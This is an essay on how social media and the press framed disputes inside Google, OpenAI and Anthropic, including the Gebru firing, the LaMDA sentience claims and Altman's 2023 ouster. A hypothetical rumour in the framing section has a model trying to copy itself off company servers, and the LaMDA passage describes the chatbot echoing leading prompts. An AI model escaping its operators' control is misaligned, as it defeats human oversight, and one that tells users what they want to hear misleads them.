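# How social media tells the story of disputes inside AI companies, and what the public learns about AI safety from it

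## AI companies, online platforms and the terms used here

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or a loss of human control. Staff at the companies that build the most capable systems have long disagreed about it, and since 2020 several of those disagreements, at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have become public. News of them has spread largely through social media, in resignation posts on X, leaked documents and speculative Reddit threads, which newspaper stories then draw on. Many online accounts attribute a dispute to a chief executive's character or describe it as a fight between rival belief groups. Some also cover the disagreement about safety itself, such as how long to test a model before release, while others omit it.

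### The three companies

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to expand its research and products. The nonprofit's board kept control, so it could dismiss the head of a very valuable business. In November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within five days. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, which must advance a stated public purpose as well as its commercial interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors of the business and can replace them at any time.

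Dario Amodei left OpenAI and in 2021 founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reports that he left because he wanted to build a more trusted model. Anthropic makes Claude and is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, states that a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors and that the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company.

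Google DeepMind is a unit of Google. DeepMind started in 2010, and Google acquired it in 2014, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023). In April 2023, Google DeepMind (2023) announced that DeepMind and the Brain team from Google's research division were merging to form the present unit, led by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

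### What people disagree about

"Safety" covers several separate questions, and a person can be cautious on one and relaxed on another.

Some researchers want AI companies to slow down, especially before recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Others think that a careful company that slows down alone lets a careless one take the lead. Anthropic seems to lean towards the second view. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that recursive self-improvement is its core business plan.

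How much to test is a narrower question than how fast to move overall. Two people who want the same pace can still disagree about whether testers need three weeks or eight, which dangers they should look for, and what result should stop a release.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, traced who decides whether a model is safe enough to release at OpenAI and Anthropic. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision. A committee of the Foundation can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Authority is less clear at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus that managers defer to the board on such a decision. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical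 of OpenAI's restructuring, counts 20 concessions that two state attorneys general won from OpenAI. It regards the most important as the requirement that directors consider only the mission in safety and security decisions.

People also disagree about which harms to prioritize, though a person can worry about both present and future ones. Discrimination and copyright infringement are happening now. Existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, lies in the future if it is real. Stanusch and Rogers (2026) argue in *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy* that talk of future superintelligence draws attention away from present harms. They base this on their interpretation of a set of posts and did not measure anyone's attention.

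The last question is whether a company can regulate itself. After Altman's dismissal, the EU lawmaker Brando Benifei wrote that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders". The tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can hardly judge how well these companies govern themselves, because the law requires them to publish so little. This lack of disclosure is also one reason posts and leaks carry so much weight in this field, as there is often little other information.

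### What each platform does to a story

On X, formerly Twitter, people write short posts and share other people's by reposting them, with or without a comment. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the code that X published in January 2026 shows that the feed mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts that a machine-learning system finds elsewhere on the platform, and orders them all by how likely the user is to engage with them. The feed therefore ranks a post about who betrayed whom and a post about test procedures by the same prediction, which does not measure accuracy.

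X is still a valuable source. In *X has been indispensable in the OpenAI saga*, Meyer (2023) writes that he had given up his account in disgust weeks earlier but found himself reading X that November because the people at the centre of the crisis were posting there themselves. Users can now also call on Grok, the model built into X, in the middle of a public thread, and its answer becomes part of the thread (*@GrokSet*, 2026).

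Reddit and Hacker News (a forum for programmers and start-up founders) use readers' votes to rank comments, so the explanation at the top is the one that the forum's most active readers liked. Reddit consists of thousands of communities, called subreddits, each with its own subject and rules, and the top explanation for the same event can differ between them.

LessWrong and the EA Forum also have votes, but their users write at length, and a fair number of them work in AI safety or know people who do. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Part of the movement gives priority to existential risk. A thread from 29 December 2020, preserved by Longterm Wiki, is an example of what insiders can add. It began with a link to OpenAI's announcement that Dario Amodei was leaving. Commenters tracked who else was leaving, and one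 later confirmed that about 90% of the people discussed had founded or joined Anthropic. The weakness of such forums is that their members share many assumptions that a newcomer may not notice.

People use LinkedIn to promote themselves professionally. Stanusch and Rogers compared how LinkedIn and X users discussed Altman's dismissal and return. On LinkedIn, they found people portraying Altman as a lone genius and returning hero, and many using the news to advertise courses or themselves. On X, they found more dissent, including distrust of self-regulation and complaints about racism and the dominance of white men in the industry. The contrast is plausible, but their sampling probably exaggerates it. They searched LinkedIn for Altman's name, but collected X posts from people at organisations they had found through searches such as "AI justice", "AI ethics" and "AI harms", which were likely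 to turn up critics.

Podcasts and newsletters are slower. Fortune (2024) reported that Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, gave her first extensive account in an interview six months afterwards. By then, most of the online audience had settled on a version of events. Newsletter writers read documents that few others open. Mowshowitz published his close reading of Anthropic's prospectus two days after the company filed it, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* highlighted the nonprofit's veto over new models in OpenAI's agreements.

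The owners of X and LinkedIn have a stake in the outcome of disputes at OpenAI. Elon Musk, who owns X, co-founded OpenAI and now competes with it through Grok. EMARKETER's *How the OpenAI drama could affect social media* pointed out that Microsoft owns LinkedIn and is a key investor in OpenAI. Neither fact shows that an owner influenced which posts users saw.

### An early measurement on Reddit

For *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*, Qi, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected 33,912 comments from 388 subreddits, written between the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and 8 June 2023. Software grouped the comments into topics by the similarity of their language. The largest topic was whether AI is conscious or intelligent. OpenAI and the AI industry was also among the ten largest, with 1,112 comments, more of them negative than positive. The words most characteristic of that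 topic already included "altman", five months before Sam Altman's dismissal. None of the ten largest topics had safety testing or catastrophe as its main subject.

The team then took the ten subreddits with the most comments and compared the seven about technology with the other three. Users of the technology forums mainly discussed technical progress, while those on r/Futurology and r/wallstreetbets (a forum for stock traders) showed more interest in social consequences such as lost jobs. This difference fits the idea that a story about an AI company reaches audiences with different concerns.

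The further finding that the technology forums are more "polarised" is weaker. It rests on higher scores for both positive and negative emotional words, and the difference in positive words was significant only at the 10% level. The technology group also combined forums with opposite moods. Negative comments outnumbered positive ones in r/technology, while the reverse was true in r/OpenAI and r/ChatGPT. Combining such forums can raise both scores even if no single community is divided. The grouping is also debatable, because r/Futurology counted as non-technical and r/singularity alone supplied 36% of the comments in the comparison. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) has since followed one subreddit over a much longer period.

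### Frames, and one resignation told three ways

A frame presents selected aspects of an event in a way that can define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and propose a remedy, though it need not do all four. The definition goes back to *Framing*, by the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993). A post that says only "she was pushed out" gives a cause and hints at a judgement, but leaves the reader to infer the problem and the remedy.

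What a writer leaves out may matter as much as what they include. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the researchers described the safer programme as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when it was described as letting 400 die. Entman also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone who read it, and this applies to everything on social media.

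Three frames recur in accounts of disputes at AI companies. A personality frame attributes the dispute to the character, ambition or relationships of the people involved. An ideology frame attributes it to a conflict between belief groups, usually effective altruists and supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc). E/acc is an online movement that began in 2022 and favours building AI as fast as possible. An issue frame attributes the dispute to disagreement over a specific question.

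An invented case shows the difference. A company plans eight weeks of safety tests for a new model. A competitor announces a release, and the chief executive cuts the tests to three weeks. The safety manager objects in writing because the test of whether the model can help someone break into computer networks takes six weeks. The tests that finish turn up nothing serious. The chief executive approves the release, as the company's rules allow, and the manager resigns. The chief executive had also passed the manager over for promotion that spring, and the manager belongs to a local effective altruism group.

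| | Personality frame | Ideology frame | Issue frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Two leaders have fallen out | A belief group wants control of the company | The model went out before a key test ended |
| Cause | Resentment over the promotion | A "doomer" who wants to stop AI | Competition, and a rule that lets the chief executive decide alone |
| Moral judgement | The manager is being petty | The group is a danger to progress | The company took a risk on other people's behalf |
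| Remedy | Ignore the manager | Keep such people out of AI companies | Finish the test, or let an independent body stop releases |
| Facts left out | The shortened schedule and the unfinished test | The objection concerned one test of one model | The promotion, the group, and the clean results so far |

("Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for people who think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe.)

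People on the other side of the dispute can use each frame too. They can use the personality frame to make the chief executive the villain, the ideology frame to blame reckless accelerationists, and the issue frame to defend the release because three weeks of tests found nothing. Every sentence in every version might be accurate. Readers are entitled to know about the lost promotion because it affects how far to trust the manager's account, but it has no bearing on whether the network test needs six weeks.

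Real disputes rarely fit a single frame, and an issue frame and a personality frame can each be partly right about the same departure. According to a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, but also after struggles over power and credit that caused personal wounds.

### Rumours, leaks, statements and resignation posts

Readers have to tell apart four kinds of message, which the invented company can also illustrate. Suppose an anonymous account claims, before the manager says anything in public, that the model tried to copy itself off the company's servers. This is a rumour, an unverified claim that people pass on while they try to explain an uncertain event, and it may be true or false.

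A leak is non-public information or documents released without the organisation's permission, such as the manager's written objection if an employee sends it to a reporter. A genuine leaked document can still mislead, because the leaker chose which pages to send. Leaks and rumours can also overlap, since an anonymous post that claims to quote an internal memo remains a rumour until someone establishes that the memo exists.

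An authorised statement is one that the organisation has approved, such as a company's announcement that its model "met our safety standards". Readers know who is speaking and can hold the company to its words later, but the statement would be true even if the company had lowered its standards the week before.

The manager's resignation post comes from a named person with direct knowledge, who has a reputation to lose by lying. But it gives only one side, and it may be incomplete for reasons the reader cannot see. The writer may have a duty of confidentiality, or may have signed a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a person to criticise a present or former employer. Vague wording in such a post can therefore mean either that the writer has little to report or that they have a great deal to report but a contract prevents them from saying it.

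### What a view count measures

News stories about such posts often cite the number of views on X. A view is one recorded display of a post. X's *About view counts* explains that anyone logged in who sees a post counts, wherever on the platform they see it. The same person can count more than once, for example by looking at a post on the web and again on a phone, and authors' views of their own posts also count. X's developer documentation defines a related measure, impressions, as the number of times a post appeared on a user's screen, again without removing repeats, so scrolling past a post may be enough to count.

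The count can also understate a post's audience, because it leaves out people who see the post embedded in a news article or in a screenshot on another platform. Older posts have no view count, which rules out a simple comparison between the disputes of 2020 and those of 2026. A post with five million views has reached an unknown number of people, probably well under five million on X itself, and some of them will have reposted it to disagree.

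## 2020 to 2022: two disputes at Google and a quiet split at OpenAI

### Timnit Gebru and the paper Google wanted withdrawn

On the evening of 2 December 2020, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru wrote on Twitter that Google had fired her. She and Margaret Mitchell led the company's Ethical AI team. Gebru was known for showing that commercial software for detecting gender in faces was nearly perfect on white men but highly inaccurate on Black women. She was also used to arguing in public. *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society* (2021) recounts that in June 2020 she told Facebook's Yann LeCun on Twitter that she was "sick of this framing" after he blamed an image program's bias on biased data.

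Her dispute with Google was over a paper about large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots. She had written it with Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, and others. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) gives the fullest account. In November a Google executive, Megan Kacholia, gave Gebru a week to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. Kacholia sent Gebru's manager a list of objections and told him to read it to her rather than send it. According to Gebru's notes, the objections were that the paper handled its topics "casually" and was too bleak. Nobody told her who had written the list. She replied with a six-page response, and Kacholia again asked her to confirm that the paper would be withdrawn.

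Gebru then sent two emails. In one she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made the process more transparent in future. Otherwise, she said, she would leave after taking time to settle her team. The other went to an internal list for women at Google Brain and their allies, and Platformer published it in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. In it she urged colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity "because it doesn't make a difference", and accused Google of silencing marginalised people.

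Kacholia refused the terms the next day and wrote that the end of Gebru's employment "should happen faster than your email reflects". She also objected to parts of the email to the list as conduct unfit for a Google manager. Google has maintained that Gebru resigned. "I hadn't resigned," Gebru tweeted, in a post that ACS reproduced. Her team coined the word "resignated", according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021). "Fired" seems the better word, because although Gebru had said she might leave, Google chose the date and cited misconduct, which is a reason to dismiss someone rather than to accept a resignation.

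The two sides also disagreed about the review. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, told staff that the authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, when the rules required two weeks for review. Vice reported that they submitted it for review on 7 October and that Google approved it a day later. Vice also cited figures from the staff group Google Walkout for Real Change, which found that 41% of reviews came after the deadline. That group supported Gebru, but if its figures are right, Google was enforcing a rule against her that it often ignored.

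### What the paper argued, and what reached Twitter

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues used earlier research, rather than new experiments, to question whether the benefits of ever larger language models outweighed their drawbacks.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" lists environmental damage among the risks of large language models. It cites an estimate that one especially demanding training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. The people climate change hits first, such as residents of the Maldives, seldom get a large model in their own language.

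Another concern was that training text is skewed even when it is a huge sample of the internet. OpenAI chose GPT-2's training pages from links on Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men. Filtering can make this worse, because a list of banned sexual words also removes pages written by and for gay and transgender people. Bender and colleagues proposed that developers collect only as much text as they can document, because nobody can trace a harm back to the data without a description of it.

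They also thought researchers were wasting effort on beating language tests that a program could pass without understanding anything. They described a model as stitching together sequences of words according to probability and "without any reference to meaning". This is the "stochastic parrot" of the title, and it referred to systems such as GPT-3, which were far weaker than those of 2026. Readers supply the meaning themselves, so fluent text can mislead them even though no one is accountable for its truth. In one example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them". The conclusion warns that programs built to mimic people convincingly carry a risk of extreme harm.

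The public could see little of this in the first days. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarised the main risks on 4 December, but Bender had asked the magazine not to publish the draft. AI researchers passed copies around, and many found the paper unremarkable, but most other people were taking sides without being able to read it.

The New York Times report by Metz and Wakabayashi (2020) opened with Gebru's criticism of minority hiring and of biases in AI systems. A newsletter post by alphabetworkers was titled *Black Lives Apparently Don't Matter*, and Kahn (2020), in *Google ethics researcher's departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers*, connected the case to other Google critics. The coverage conveyed her paper's concern with bias well because it suited a story about a Black woman whom a company had pushed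 out. Linking the two was fair, since the paper is partly about who bears the harm. The paper's proposal to document training data and its warning about imitating people fit that story less easily.

Dean narrowed the argument further by writing to staff that the paper ignored newer work on saving energy and reducing bias. This led people to dispute its reference list, which had 128 entries. A Google researcher tweeted that when reviewers checked his own papers, they had only ever looked for sensitive material. People now discussed the paper's merits mainly as evidence of whether Google was being honest. Even after the paper was published, the podcaster Charrington felt the need to say in *Can Language Models Be Too Big?* that his interview with Bender and Mitchell would focus on the paper's message.

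An open letter of protest had more than 1,400 signatures from Google staff and 1,900 from outsiders by 4 December. Desmond (2020) later reported 2,278 and 3,114 in *Google Wades Into Controversy with Dismissal of AI Ethicist Timnit Gebru*. According to Allyn (2020), the signatories wanted managers to explain how and why they had rejected the paper, and called the dismissal retaliation. They were thus judging how Google had behaved, and someone who disagreed with the paper could have signed. Fortune (2020) reported that Google declined to comment on the letter.

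Google's eventual response followed the more popular account of the dispute. Dean apologised for how he had handled Gebru's exit, and the company began to grade executives on workforce diversity, NDTV reported. Gebru had also asked for a more transparent review of research, but Simonite found that Google moved in the other direction. Projects on sensitive or commercial topics would now need more input from lawyers and product teams.

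Coverage that focused on Gebru's personality could also work against her. One Google researcher told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm", citing a heated argument on an internal mailing list. Anonymous Reddit users had also described the argument. Gebru did not deny that it became heated, but said it had forced attention to how Google treated women.

### The OpenAI departures, then and later

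Less than four weeks after Gebru's tweet, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably involve less product development and more research. Altman said he looked forward to "a collaborative relationship with them for years to come". OpenAI also quoted Amodei's remarks to staff, in which he thanked Altman, said he was proud of their work, and said everyone shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence.

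The remark about products is the only hint of disagreement. OpenAI had launched its first commercial product that year, and the same announcement put Mira Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships. On LessWrong, the thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* began with a reader asking what the new project was. Someone had posted on the forum that August to ask whether OpenAI's work might unintentionally increase existential risk, but the announcement didn't link Amodei's decision to that worry.

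Later versions give clearer motives, including Amodei's wish for a more trusted model and the struggles over power and credit. Reference pages give the simplest version. You On AI Field Guide's *Amodei's Departure from OpenAI*, for example, attributes the exit to a conviction that the gap between "safety rhetoric and safety practice" had grown too wide. It also dates the departure to spring 2021, months after OpenAI announced it. The page shows how later accounts can reduce several motives to one, but it is not evidence of what anyone thought in 2020.

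These accounts can all be true, but each comes from people with a stake in how the split is seen. OpenAI had reason not to advertise a quarrel over safety, and Anthropic benefits from having started with one. The polite farewells fit a friendly parting, but also a bitter one between people who expect to meet again. The difference over products and research is the best supported, since OpenAI mentioned it at the time, although Anthropic later sold products too. In 2020, the public did not learn how unsafe the founders thought OpenAI was or which decisions they objected to.

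### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In autumn 2021, Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, began testing LaMDA, the company's system for building chatbots, for discriminatory language. Its output about its own rights and personhood persuaded him that it was sentient, or able to feel. In April 2022 he sent executives a memo, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, built around a long exchange with the system. The Washington Post made the matter public on 11 June in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022). Tiku reported that two senior Google staff had looked into Lemoine's claims and dismissed them. Lemoine had invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoken to a representative of a congressional committee, and Google had put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy.

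Google told the Post that its reviewers had found nothing to support Lemoine's claim and "lots of evidence against it". Its spokesman argued that such systems imitate exchanges in millions of sentences. This explains how a program could talk about feelings without having them, but it does not describe a test of whether the program has them.

Lemoine (2022) also published the transcript, noting that he and a collaborator had combined several sessions and edited some of their own prompts but none of the replies. The prompts are a large part of the problem. Early on, Lemoine told the system that he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. The system answered yes. Later he explained that the conversation was meant to convince more engineers that it was a person. One reply listed spending time with friends and family as something the system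 enjoyed.

Lemoine did raise the right problem when he asked LaMDA how he could tell that its feelings were real. LaMDA replied that its code had variables that kept track of emotions. Lemoine answered that the system was a network of billions of weights, and that if some of them corresponded to feelings, "we don't know how to find them".

Tiku tested LaMDA herself by asking whether it ever thought of itself as a person, and the reply was no. Lemoine said that it had told her what she wanted to hear, and advised her on how to phrase her prompts for a second attempt, which went more smoothly. But if a yes is evidence of sentience and a no is only politeness, no answer can count against the claim. A fairer test would have included neutral questions and questions that led toward a no, and specified beforehand which replies would count against sentience. Even consistent replies would have been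 weak evidence, because a system trained on human writing will describe feelings whether or not it has them.

It was not clear what was being claimed about LaMDA. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) found five claims in circulation: that LaMDA was sentient, was a person, had a soul, had feelings and was human. Lemoine had asserted few of them directly. They would need different kinds of evidence, and it is hard to think of any that could show LaMDA had a soul.

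Much of the discussion was about Lemoine instead. Tiku wrote that he "may have been predestined to believe in LaMDA", and described his conservative Christian childhood, his ordination as a mystic Christian priest and his study of the occult. Michigan Public's headline (2022) was about the engineer who thinks a chatbot has a soul. Lemoine had encouraged this by writing that his opinions on LaMDA's personhood and sentience rested on his religious beliefs. His religion was relevant to how he had reached his conclusion, but it did not show whether he was right.

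The linguists' blog Language Log opened its post with a researcher's joke tweet about the discovery. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, reported that AI researchers broadly agreed Lemoine was wrong. A writer at Daily Kos was more sympathetic, reasoning that the transcript, if authentic and accurate, did provide plausible evidence of sentience. But even an accurate transcript would show only what the system produced in response to those prompts.

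The argument over Lemoine also drew attention away from questions that did not depend on whether the chatbot was sentient. Mitchell, whom Google had fired in February 2021, told Tiku that she worried about how the illusion of sentience would affect people, the danger she and Gebru had written about. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that Lemoine and Google both focused on a yes-or-no question about consciousness, and asks instead what Google owed to users after designing a system that invites attachment. After Google fired Lemoine, he told Prater (2022) that he was not trying to convince the public that the chatbot was sentient, but did want people to know about its biases.

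### Who spoke first, and with what documents

| | Gebru | OpenAI departures | Lemoine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public account | Her tweets | A company statement | A newspaper interview |
| Documents available early | Her email and Dean's reply, but not the paper | The statement | A transcript with edited prompts |
| Frame that won | A company punishes a critic | An amicable exit, later a split over safety | An eccentric believes in a machine |
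| Question that lost out | What to do about undocumented training data | Which decisions at OpenAI the founders opposed | What would count as evidence of sentience |

Speaking first let Gebru and OpenAI choose the words that others then used or disputed, but it did not help Lemoine, whose claim almost every expert rejected. More documents did not bring more attention to the underlying issue either. In Gebru's case, the early documents were mostly about conduct, so people argued about that. With only three cases, this is just a possible pattern to look for in later disputes.

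### When the treatment of a critic is a safety issue

Some personal stories are relevant to AI safety. Google relied partly on its own researchers to find faults in its systems, and outsiders could see little of what they found. If researchers can lose their jobs for reporting a fault, others will report fewer faults, and the public will hear about even fewer.

There are signs that this happened at Google. Simonite reports that another researcher, Nicholas Carlini, complained internally that company lawyers had altered a later paper on language models. He wrote in an email that the changes played down the problems the paper described and removed references to Google's technology. Mitchell had earlier told executives that publishing the *Stochastic Parrots* paper would support the company's claim that it could police itself. Suppressing the paper undermined that claim, and nine Democrats in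 Congress wrote to ask about Google's commitment to preventing harm from AI.

A mistreated critic can still be wrong, though, and a company can discipline one for reasons other than retaliation. Simonite could not establish who decided to block Gebru's paper or why, and some staff suspected a turf war between teams. Google said it fired Mitchell for taking confidential documents out of its systems. She had run a script to collect her notes on alleged discrimination, and her lawyers said the real reason was her complaints about race and gender. Lemoine also saw a pattern in how Google treated its ethics staff, according to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, but two senior people had examined his claim about LaMDA before the company disciplined him, whereas Gebru could not find out who had objected to her work.

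The most useful details are therefore who could stop the work, for what reasons, and whether the critic could see the objections and answer them. Details about a childhood in Louisiana or a sharp tone on a mailing list don't show this. In April 2021 some founding editors of a journal of AI ethics proposed that company researchers disclose who had vetted their work, and that corporate labs set up channels for whistleblowers. One contributor, Savannah Thais, told Simonite that they had already been trying to raise the issue, and that Gebru's firing "catapulted" it into a more mainstream conversation.

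## November 2023: OpenAI's five-day crisis told as the story of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board made the first public statement about its dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023, but it gave no example of what he had done. Within hours, his colleagues and supporters were explaining the dismissal on X. Most of the evidence about the directors' actual reasons came out between March 2024 and May 2026, much of it given under oath.

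### From 17 to 22 November

OpenAI's board had six members: Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three directors from outside the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Sutskever and the three outside directors signed the document ending Altman's employment on Thursday 16 November, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026), and the rest of the crisis happened largely in public.

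- Friday 17 November: OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would be interim chief executive. The directors wrote that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for them to do their job. A spokesperson did not immediately answer when the Associated Press (2023) asked what the lack of candour was about. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit the company that afternoon. Three more people followed, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).
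- Saturday 18 November: Staff began posting hearts on X to show that they wanted Altman back. Hundreds took part over the weekend, and many also posted the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people".
- Sunday 19 November: The board wrote that it "firmly stands by its decision", and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch.
- Monday 20 November: Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI unit, and OpenAI staff threatened in an open letter to join them there. Sutskever signed the letter, and wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Over 700 of about 770 employees signed, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's. Field gives the eventual number as more than 750.
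- Tuesday 21 November: The board agreed to rehire Altman. OpenAI announced this late in the evening in San Francisco, so much of the world read it on Wednesday 22 November. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers also joined.

### Who explained the dismissal

The phrase "not consistently candid" could describe anything from fraud to a forgotten email. Field writes that the announcement immediately set off conspiracy theories on X. Some people blamed a fight between effective altruists and accelerationists, and a rumour about an algorithm called Q* soon spread.

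Brockman gave the first detailed account of the dismissal in a chronology he posted on X that Friday night, which described how Sutskever had told Altman the news in a video call. The chronology was useful but covered only how the directors had acted, because Brockman and Altman said they were still trying to work out what had happened. The staff letter also focused on how the directors had acted. Its signatories objected to "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman" and complained that the directors had given no written evidence for their allegations.

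On the first evening, Ron Conway, a well-known start-up investor, called the dismissal a board coup of a kind not seen since Apple's directors pushed out Steve Jobs in 1985. Many others made the same comparison, and Altman's return five days later seemed to complete it, because Jobs had gone back to Apple in 1997 and rescued the company. But someone who knew the crisis only as "another Steve Jobs" would have missed two differences. Jobs had lost a struggle with Apple's chief executive over how to run the business, whereas OpenAI's directors accused Altman of not being straight with them. OpenAI's directors also answered to a charity's mission rather than to shareholders, as Apple's did.

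"Coup", which SiliconANGLE put in a headline on the first day, was also a poor word because it suggests that the directors seized power. They already had the power to dismiss the chief executive. The next day, Fortune (2023) took another personal angle, reporting that Elon Musk's recruitment of Sutskever for OpenAI was a big reason why Musk and the Google co-founder Larry Page were no longer friends. This background could not explain why Sutskever had voted against Altman.

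Six months later, Fortune (2024) concluded that the lack of clear reasons for his firing had made Altman appear "wronged by a bunch of clumsy amateurs for no good reason".

In a deposition on 1 October 2025 for the Musk v. OpenAI lawsuit, Sutskever said he had not shown Altman the memo he wrote against him because he thought that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent the memo to the outside directors using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. Such secrecy helps a board reach a decision, but it leaves few people ready to defend the decision when it becomes public.

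Murati might have defended the board's decision. She had supplied much of the material against Altman, but she was the first to sign the staff letter. Toner testified that Murati would not serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." In June 2026 Murati said at a Bloomberg conference that she had concluded the decision might be catastrophic for the company, and that she believed OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly.

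### A hero on LinkedIn, and critics on X

Stanusch and Rogers found the contrast between LinkedIn and X while studying how people in and around the AI industry discussed the crisis. They were looking for "imaginaries", by which they mean shared pictures of what a technology is and where it is going, which people repeat until the pictures seem settled.

On 14 December 2023, researchers searched LinkedIn for Altman's name, hashtag and account, and collected about 1,900 posts. They used software to draw a network of hashtags used together. Then they read ten posts from each main cluster, and the 50 posts mentioning Altman's account that got the most likes, comments and reposts.

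X had closed its research access to outsiders earlier that year, so the team chose accounts first and then looked for relevant posts. They compiled a list of 101 AI-related organisations, including companies, campaign groups and government bodies, from the top 50 results of six Google searches. Three searches used the three terms likely to turn up critics, and the others used "AI research", "AI safety" and "AI risk". The team looked for up to three people with X accounts at each organisation. They collected about 1,700 posts, of which about 280 mentioned Altman or OpenAI. They mapped who had reposted whom and closely read the most-liked posts from the two most prominent accounts in each cluster.

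Stanusch and Rogers call the LinkedIn portrait of Altman as a returning hero "techno-hagiography", after the word for the life of a saint. The posts also presented him as a visionary who should have the power to continue. Stanusch and Rogers reworded the posts to protect the people who wrote them. In their paraphrases, one user called Altman a "Tech Hercules", and another wrote that his return was a new page in the history of technology. They connect this portrait to an old myth in which one exceptional man, usually white, drives progress that nobody can stop. This personality frame also implies a remedy, which is to give Altman his company back.

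Stanusch and Rogers use "regulatory ambivalence" to describe the view that AI needs rules but that the industry should write them. Some LinkedIn users doubted that governments were competent to regulate AI. Others wanted technology companies to govern themselves more firmly to prevent another crisis like OpenAI's. Stanusch and Rogers argue that this view weakens outside criticism, because the industry admits there is a problem and then presents itself as best able to solve it. The view looks odd given its timing, because OpenAI's nonprofit board, a prominent attempt at self-government, had just failed to uphold its most important decision.

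They also found posts about superintelligence and human extinction, many prompted by Q*, and grouped these under "longtermism". The label seems too broad, because longtermism is usually the moral view that improving the far future is a leading priority, and someone guessing what a secret algorithm can do may not hold that view.

The longtermist theme also appeared on X, where the researchers name two themes in the dissent. "Governing urgency" combines distrust of self-regulation with a demand that governments act now, and "intersectionality" covers complaints about racism and white male leaders. Some users who made these complaints pointed to posts in which, according to Stanusch and Rogers, an OpenAI research head had called for the annihilation of Palestinians. He deleted the posts, and the company did not address them. Other users discussed the copyrighted work used to train AI models,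 or how hard it is even for insiders to predict what a model will do. The researchers found no debate about the environment or AI's effect on labour.

None of the themes concerns the board's complaint that Altman had not been candid. Admirers praised his vision and critics attacked the industry he represented, but neither group had been told what he had allegedly concealed.

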